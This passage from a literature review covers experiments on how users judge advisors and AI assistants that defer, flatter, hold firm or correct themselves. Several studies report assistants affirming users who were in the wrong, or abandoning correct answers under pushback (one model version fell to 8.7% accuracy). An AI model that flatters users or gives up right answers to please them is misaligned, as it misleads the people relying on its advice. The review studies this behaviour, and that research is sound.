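Jaquiery's explanation is that the quiz was too hard for participants to use their own answers to judge the advisors. Participants' first answers were right about 60% of the time, and the two advisors were right 80% and 59% of the time. Under the formula for agreement, the better advisor would agree with participants only about four percentage points more often, which is less than one extra agreement in the 14 questions they answered with each advisor. In the dot task, the gap was about eight points over 30 trials with each advisor, or two to three extra agreements. People may therefore be least able to recognise a good advisor on subjects they know little about, which is where they most need one.

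### Advisors who show trust in the judge

An advisor who accepts a judge's answer also shows some trust in the judge. In *Trust is a two-way street*, Haran and Weisel (2025) tested whether an advisor's trust makes people more willing to follow the advice. Four of their five experiments began with a trust game. The advisor received ten points, worth money in a later draw, and passed either one or all ten to another player. The researchers tripled the points passed on, and the other player could later return some of them.

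The advisors had recorded their decisions and advice in an earlier session, without knowing anything about the people they would advise. They earned more for accurate advice but gained nothing if anyone followed it. So their generosity was not evidence that their advice was good.

People followed the generous advisors much more often anyway. In the first experiment, 184 participants saw a grid of coloured cells for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. Their advisor had seen it for eight seconds. When the two disagreed, participants switched to the advisor's answer 62.5% of the time if the advisor had passed them all ten points, and 37.6% of the time if the advisor had passed them one.

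Another experiment, with 404 participants, tested whether trust helps people use advice well. Participants estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing ten of them, and then received advice from someone who had seen either 20 or five. Haran and Weisel calculated that the best weight to give the advice was 0.72 when the advisor had seen 20 numbers and 0.31 when the advisor had seen five. Participants gave more weight to trusting advisors in both cases. This brought them closer to the best weight when the advisor was better informed, but led them to give too much weight to advisors who knew less.

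Participants in that experiment also thought the trusting advisors had been more accurate. When the advisors were well informed, participants estimated that a trusting advisor had given accurate advice 5.74 times out of eight, compared with 3.92 for a distrusting one. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, the estimates hardly differed (5.03 and 4.70), yet participants still gave the trusting advisor's advice more weight. Higher perceived accuracy is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

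In an experiment with 609 participants, some received advice from a person who had trusted or distrusted someone else. They gave more weight to advisors who had been trusting, by 0.43 of a standard deviation, even though they owed them nothing, so reciprocity is not the whole explanation either. The effect was 0.76 when the advisor had trusted the participant, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Being trusted by one person did not make participants significantly more willing to follow advice from another, so a good mood or a general openness to advice does not seem to be the cause.

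In these experiments, trusting advisors also gave participants more points, so gratitude for the money could have played a part. The last experiment avoided this by asking 202 employed people in Israel to imagine that a senior colleague either chose them to lead an important presentation or didn't trust them to do it. In the scenario, he recommended a candidate for a job in their department a month later. Participants said they were more likely to follow the recommendation if he had trusted them. They also rated him as more competent and reported a stronger wish to repay him, and both differences statistically accounted for part of the effect.

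Haran and Weisel compared trust with distrust, not with neutral behaviour, so trust may have increased an advisor's influence, distrust may have reduced it, or both. Advisors who give up an answer also cast doubt on it, whereas the advisors in these experiments could pass on ten points without casting doubt on their estimate of an average. The experiments show that goodwill can increase an advisor's influence, but not that it would outweigh visible doubt about the advisor's knowledge.

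### Which effects could apply to a machine

Reciprocity of influence is less likely than the other effect to apply to a machine. In both of Mahmoodi's studies, it disappeared when participants believed their partner was a computer, but those computers only placed a dot on a screen. An assistant that thanks the user for a correction might seem more like a person and so trigger the norm of reciprocity, but neither study tested this.

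Judging an advisor by agreement could apply more easily to software, because a person needs only two answers and some confidence in their own, without having to believe that the advisor has feelings, wants influence or will return a favour. Pescetelli and Yeung did not test this with software, though, as their simulated advisors had human faces and voices.

Mahmoodi's results with computers show a limit to this effect. When a computer moved towards participants' answers, they did not rate its performance higher, and it did not gain influence over them. Participants saw its first answer before it moved, and they may have judged it by that answer alone. People may therefore give a machine less credit for agreeing after a change of answer than for agreeing from the start, especially when they can still see the first answer.

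The effect that Haran and Weisel found may apply only partly to AI assistants. An assistant has no money to entrust to a user and loses nothing if the user lets it down, so deferring to the user is a weaker sign of trust than when a person entrusts ten points to someone. But participants also inferred competence from trust, and a user might likewise infer that an assistant that defers to them is competent.

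### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had an advisor abandon an answer because the judge objected to it and then advise the same judge on another question. Mahmoodi's partners came closest, but they responded to a dot on a screen, not an objection, and they usually kept part of their own answer. The experiments on inconsistent estimators and changing forecasts involved no objection. In the research on backing down, most of the raters were onlookers, and the investors who objected were deciding whom to support, not whose advice to take. The common claim that an advisor who gives in loses credibility with the person who objected therefore has only indirect support, from studies with similar designs.

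A direct test would need only a few changes to the usual judge–advisor system. The judge would answer a question, hear a different answer from the advisor, and object without giving a reason. Researchers would randomly assign advisors to keep their answer or switch to the judge's, then measure the weight of advice on the next question as usual. They would tell only some judges the right answer to the first question.

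The explanations predict different results. If reciprocity matters most, judges should give more weight to a human advisor who gave way, even if they don't think the advisor is more accurate. If judges treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, they should also give that advisor more weight, but the increase should be smaller if they learn that the advisor's first answer was right. If they take inconsistency as a sign of weakness, as Falk and Zimmermann's principals did, they should give the advisor less weight.

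Judges may give less weight to an advisor who has yielded even if they still think well of that advisor, because the yielding may have made them surer of themselves and less willing to take advice from anyone. Prislin and colleagues reported in 2011 that winning an argument can make persuaders surer of their own position, and Mahmoodi's participants rated their own performance higher after working with a yielding partner. To separate this effect from a loss of credibility, researchers could borrow from Haran and Weisel and have an unrelated advisor answer some of the later questions. If judges discounted both advisors equally, the cause would be their greater confidence in themselves. If they discounted only the one who had yielded, that advisor would have lost credibility.

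## How users judge assistants that yield, hold firm or correct themselves

Researchers have studied assistants that took the user's side, opposed the user or withdrew a false claim. But they did not, in any of the experiments below, randomly assign users to see an assistant keep or abandon a right answer after the user objected. That experiment is missing for human advisors too. The existing results also seem to conflict. Users trusted agreeable assistants more in some experiments and less in others, partly because they could only sometimes tell that the assistant was wrong.

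### Taking the user's side

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, came closest to testing a reversal. They had 224 American adults each discuss driverless cars with one of four assistants built on GPT-4o, in chats that averaged about six minutes. Every assistant first gave a neutral overview of the benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. Two of the assistants adapted to that opinion, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one assistant praised participants with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other stayed factual and avoided praise.

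Sun and Wang found that participants resisted the assistant less when it adapted. They measured psychological reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed towards a view. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adapting assistants and 2.75 with the consistent ones, and tone made no significant difference.

Tone affected whether the assistant seemed sincere when it adapted. Participants rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the assistant seemed, and the researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

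| Tone | Adapted to the participant | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but suspect a strategy when praise and agreement come together. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the two separate effects are less certain. Based on the published standard errors, chance would produce a gap as large as the complimentary assistant's about one time in 11, and one as large as the neutral assistant's about one time in five. The paper nevertheless calls the complimentary assistant's gap significant.

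The paper concludes that adapting raised trust in the neutral assistant and lowered it in the complimentary one. It bases this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on trust passes through another rating. Lower reactance accounted for a gain of 0.25 points, on a seven-point scale, in how reliable and expert the adapting assistants seemed. The analysis of authenticity implies that each point of authenticity added about 0.19 points on the same scale. Adapting lowered the complimentary assistant's authenticity by 0.48 points, which would have reduced trust in it by only about 0.09 points. These estimates come from separate analyses and can't simply be added, but they leave open the possibility that adapting didn't lower trust in the complimentary assistant overall.

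Participants' comments show both reactions. Among those who talked to the adapting, complimentary assistant, 26 were sceptical of it, nearly half if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. But a man who talked to the adapting, neutral assistant thought it had agreed with him because he was "making good points", not because of its programming. Another thought it was fine for an AI to adjust when the user had valid arguments. Both reasoned like someone who objects to an advisor's answer, feels sure of being right, and so gives the advisor credit for yielding.

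Many participants may not have noticed that the assistant was adapting. When asked how far its opinions had moved towards theirs, they gave the adapting assistants an average of 4.58 out of 7 and the consistent ones 4.01. The difference in tone was even less noticeable, with average ratings of 4.97 for the complimentary assistants and 4.81 for the neutral ones. One man thought that the adapting, complimentary assistant had "pleasantly countered" his statements. It would be harder to miss an assistant changing its answer after an objection.

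Compliments did not reduce trust in general, and they gave participants a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with higher trust. Of the persuasive strategies Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the most strongly associated with success. Their assistants often argued against the participant's answer, so the flattery came with disagreement. Praise may make agreement look insincere but disagreement easier to accept, though neither experiment tested this directly.

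In the driverless-car experiment, the assistant that yielded gave up a balanced position rather than an answer, on a question with no agreed answer. It did so after participants had stated an opinion but had not objected to anything. The consistent assistant described two sides and defended neither, so it was not fully steadfast.

### Agreement from the start

Users generally give higher ratings to assistants that agree with them from the start. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that people rated language models that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Matching the model's personality to the user's had a much weaker effect.

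Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied AI agreement with users about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, 804 people read a dilemma in which most human judges had thought the person asking was in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the judges. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

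In both experiments, participants trusted the affirming AI more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. In the live conversations, people who talked to the affirming model also rated themselves as more in the right in their conflict, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Users may therefore trust an assistant more because of behaviour that makes its advice worse.

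These comparisons don't show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it. The first experiment, for example, compared an affirming response with one that took the other side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) can separate the two effects because it compares an affirming assistant with a neutral one that offers several perspectives. Two of its studies also include an assistant that challenges the user.

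In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people each used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion of a social issue. One version of the chatbot gave both sides, one always supported the participant's view and one always opposed it. Constant opposition tended to lower trust in the chatbot, so agreeable assistants may get higher ratings partly because users dislike being opposed. But the people who had used the opposing chatbot were the most likely to change their opinions in the discussion that followed.

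### Holding firm at a cost in approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an assistant that tends to hold firm with others that tend to yield. They gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, different hidden instructions:

- The objective version judged claims on their merits and kept its position when challenged, unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason.
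- The soft-sycophantic version was supportive and disagreed only gently.
- The hard-sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy and moved towards the user's view when the user pushed back.
- The baseline version had no instructions of this kind.

The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. With no pressure, all four answered between 53% and 54% of general-knowledge questions correctly. On another set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic version 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%.

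In a separate study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. People who used the objective version rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustments, the gap was 0.52 points, with a plausible range of about 0.25 to 0.78. The objective version also received the lowest ratings for satisfaction and respectfulness.

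The results suggest that users can approve less of an assistant that habitually judges independently when they have no way to see the benefits. They don't show that people knowingly prefer an inaccurate assistant, because participants had not seen the accuracy tests and the policy questions had no answer key. The habit of yielding had no detectable effect on approval, since the ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline's. But participants averaged only three or four exchanges per topic, so some users of the hard-sycophantic version may never have challenged it and seen it give way.

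Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree. Participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Comments from Sun and Wang's experiment give some support to this explanation. Thirteen participants said they liked it when the assistant acknowledged their view and then offered another, which suggests that an assistant can disagree without losing goodwill.

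Although people rated the objective version lower, they averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with it, compared with 3.38 with the baseline. They became less confident in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Whether that is good depends on how confident they should have been, which is impossible to say for a question such as the four-day week. In another experiment, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average and those who used the baseline added about nine, but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality.

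Holding firm isn't always a sign of independent judgment. MIT Sloan describes research in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the more strongly it defended its original answer, but this kind of persistence is no evidence that an answer is right.

### Users who expected the assistant to correct them

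In an early experiment, users lost trust in an assistant that agreed with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave their own answer, checked it with an assistant, and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version that Carro designed to agree with whatever they said. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

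Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 people (58%) with the agreeing version. The experiment is unusual because it recorded what users did as well as what they said. However, the 58% may overstate how much people relied on the agreeing version. An assistant that always agrees gives users their own answers back, so someone who consulted it and ignored it could look the same as someone who followed it.

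Carro also showed half of each group the right answer after every question, to find out whether users objected to the false answers or to the agreement itself. Among users of the agreeing version, rated trust fell significantly only for those who saw the right answers. Of those who didn't see them, 16 followed the assistant on all three questions, yet 15 of them said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve of the 16 blamed its tendency to agree with them.

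Carro concludes that agreement alone can cause distrust, even when users don't know whether the answer is right. The comments support this, but the trust ratings don't clearly support it, and the two groups who used the agreeing version had only about 25 people each. Users were using the assistant to check a fact, and an assistant that repeats their guess doesn't help them do that. People who discuss the four-day week or a quarrel with a friend may want something else, which could partly explain why agreement raised trust in the experiments on personal conflicts.

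The agreement was also unusually obvious. Carro describes it as highly exaggerated, and many participants blamed it on the custom version or on the instructions they had to enter. Carro also excluded 70 of 170 participants (41%), including some whose custom assistant had put accuracy ahead of agreement. That rule could apply to only one group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

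Users can also lose trust when an assistant contradicts itself without any pressure. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with people who thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. One participant rejected its answer because, they said, it couldn't answer simple questions consistently. In another case, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted twice. A participant who noticed inconsistencies asked three more rounds of questions to check individual facts, and reached the right answer. Like the principals who preferred the more consistent of two estimators, these users took inconsistency as a sign of unreliability. The interviews were meant to identify what affects reliance, and there were too few to show how often users react to inconsistency this way.

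### An assistant that withdraws its own false claim

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, studied self-correction with 120 participants. Each chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food and talked about its own tastes. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants did not object to the claim. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, which the researchers presented as an expert.

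All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount, between 2.6 and 3 points on a seven-point scale. But participants rated Drew higher when it made the correction itself. The table shows their average ratings out of 7.

| Who corrected the claim | Trustworthiness | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |

Participants who saw Drew correct itself often took this as a sign of honesty. Some thought the original claim was an honest mistake, and others thought Drew was learning. When the correction came from another source, some participants began to view Drew's earlier friendliness negatively, and one suspected Drew had been nice to cover up a lie.

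The comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that self-correction avoided any damage to Drew's credibility. Participants rated Drew only at the end, after all of them had heard a false claim. Without ratings from before the error, or from people who never heard one, we can't tell whether Drew kept its credibility or just lost less of it. A stronger conclusion would need a comparison with an agent that made no errors, as in an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues that Sen and Lee cite. People in that experiment thought agents who corrected their own errors were more humanlike and capable than agents who made none.

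Participants may have credited Drew for explaining the facts rather than for admitting the error. Drew corrected the claim by asking participants for their reasons, presenting evidence and inviting them to reconsider. When Dr. Kerry did this instead, participants rated that chatbot's expertise at 5.59, almost the same as the 5.52 they gave Drew for correcting itself. Users might give much less credit to an assistant that drops an answer without giving a reason.

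A user's relationship with the chatbot may also matter. Among people who saw Drew correct itself, those who felt they had shared more about themselves changed their belief in the false claim more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. The groups were small, and the difference between the self-correction and expert groups was only just significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

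An assistant that gives in and withdraws a right answer may make the same good impression, because a user who hears it apologise may think it is honestly correcting a mistake and trust it more. But Drew's new answer was true, came with evidence, and was given without users asking for it. A user who has just objected has another obvious explanation for the change, that the assistant gave in to the objection.

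The experiment also covered only one error, so it did not test how users respond when an assistant apologises and then repeats an error. Sen and Lee discuss research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures, while a demonstrated improvement raised trust above its original level.

### Dropping right answers, as users imagine and remember it

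Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used a written description of a case to ask people about an assistant that abandons right answers. The 299 participants were American chatbot users, matched to the population by age and sex. They read that a chatbot that already has the correct answer shouldn't change it when an outside source disagrees. In the example, a chatbot correctly answers that New York State has 62 counties, and a source gives the number as 72.

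Participants mostly agreed with the principle (7.62 on a scale from 1 to 9). They then imagined learning that a particular chatbot changed its correct answers when contradicted, and rated how this would affect their trust. The ratings averaged 6.87 on a scale where 5 means no effect and 9 a strong loss of trust. About 74% said they would trust the chatbot less, and about 76% said they would use it less for factual questions.

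The remaining quarter or so did not expect to lose trust. Participants expected a slightly larger loss, averaging 7.32, if a chatbot failed to give more weight to information that brought it closer to the truth. About 88% expected to lose some trust in that case. Some people may see a willingness to change a right answer as partly good, since a chatbot can't know in advance which of its answers are right.

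Participants knew from the question that the chatbot's first answer was right, which real users usually don't know. The question also described a habit, which most users would have to infer from seeing one reversal at a time. In the question, the contradiction came from a website. A user whose own objection changed the answer might be pleased, or might not realise that anything had gone wrong. Participants had also just rated a principle that the chatbot broke, which could have encouraged them to say that breaking it would matter.

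TELUS Digital, a technology company, polled 1,000 American adults who regularly use AI assistants (eCommerceNews, *Study finds 'Are you sure?' rarely improves AI replies*, 2026). About 60% recalled asking an assistant something like "Are you sure?" at least a few times, but only 14% said that the assistant had changed its response.

CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* reports that, among people who had seen an assistant change its answer, 25% thought the new answer was more accurate, 40% thought it was about the same, 26% couldn't tell which was right, and 8% thought the new answer was worse. These percentages come from about 140 people if the 14% who saw a change are a share of everyone polled, or about 84 if they are a share of only those who had challenged an assistant.

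Few of these users thought a reversal had made the answer worse, but most didn't think it had improved the answer either. A reversal is hardest to interpret for people like the quarter who couldn't tell which answer was right. The poll relied on memory, and people may forget a change that seemed unimportant. Its questions were also only about the answer, so someone who thought the new answer was worse might still have trusted the assistant with the next question.

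### Visible errors, objections and behaviour

The table sorts the main studies by whether users could tell the assistant was wrong, whether they had pushed it to change its answer, and how the researchers measured trust.

| Study | What the assistant did | Could users tell it was wrong? | Had users objected? | How researchers measured trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | Moved from a balanced view to the user's side | No, a matter of opinion | No, they stated an opinion | Ratings |
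| Cheng and colleagues | Affirmed the user's actions in a conflict | Not from the assistant's responses | No | Ratings |
| Naveed and Fain | Judged policy opinions independently or agreed | No, a matter of opinion | They could, but the design didn't require it | Ratings |
| Carro | Agreed with the user's factual answer | Half saw the right answers | No | Ratings and continued use |
| Sen and Lee | Made a false claim, which it or another source corrected | Yes, after the correction | No | Ratings |
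| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Dropped right answers, in a description | Yes, the question told them | No, a source disagreed | Predicted trust |

Users liked agreement most when they had no way to discover that it was unwarranted. When they could see an error, they trusted the assistant less, or expected that they would. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that assistants that were repeatedly wrong kept their influence unless users received feedback. However, the studies with visible errors concerned facts, while most of the others concerned opinions or personal conflicts. Users may want accuracy on facts and support in a conflict, whether or not they can see errors. Only Carro varied the visibility of errors within one task, and the groups were too small to separate these explanations.

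The evidence is weakest in the column on objections. In every study where the assistant clearly changed its position, it did so after a stated opinion, a planned correction or an outside source, not after a user's objection. Users who object have committed themselves to an answer and may care about winning the point. They also know that they caused the change, so they are best placed to suspect that the assistant gave in. Winning would raise their trust in the assistant, while that suspicion would lower it.

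Ratings may also be a poor guide to what users do next. Fifteen people in Carro's experiment followed an assistant on all three questions and then described it as unreliable. Following it may have meant keeping their own answers, but users in other experiments have adopted new answers from an assistant they rated poorly. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people who trusted the objective version less did not talk to it less.

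The direct test proposed for human advisors would also work with an assistant. It would need four groups, because the assistant would either keep or drop its answer, and users would either learn the right answer or not. If 75% of users normally followed the assistant's next piece of advice, but only 60% did after a reversal, researchers would need about 150 people per group, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cheng and colleagues recruited more people than that for each of their experiments.
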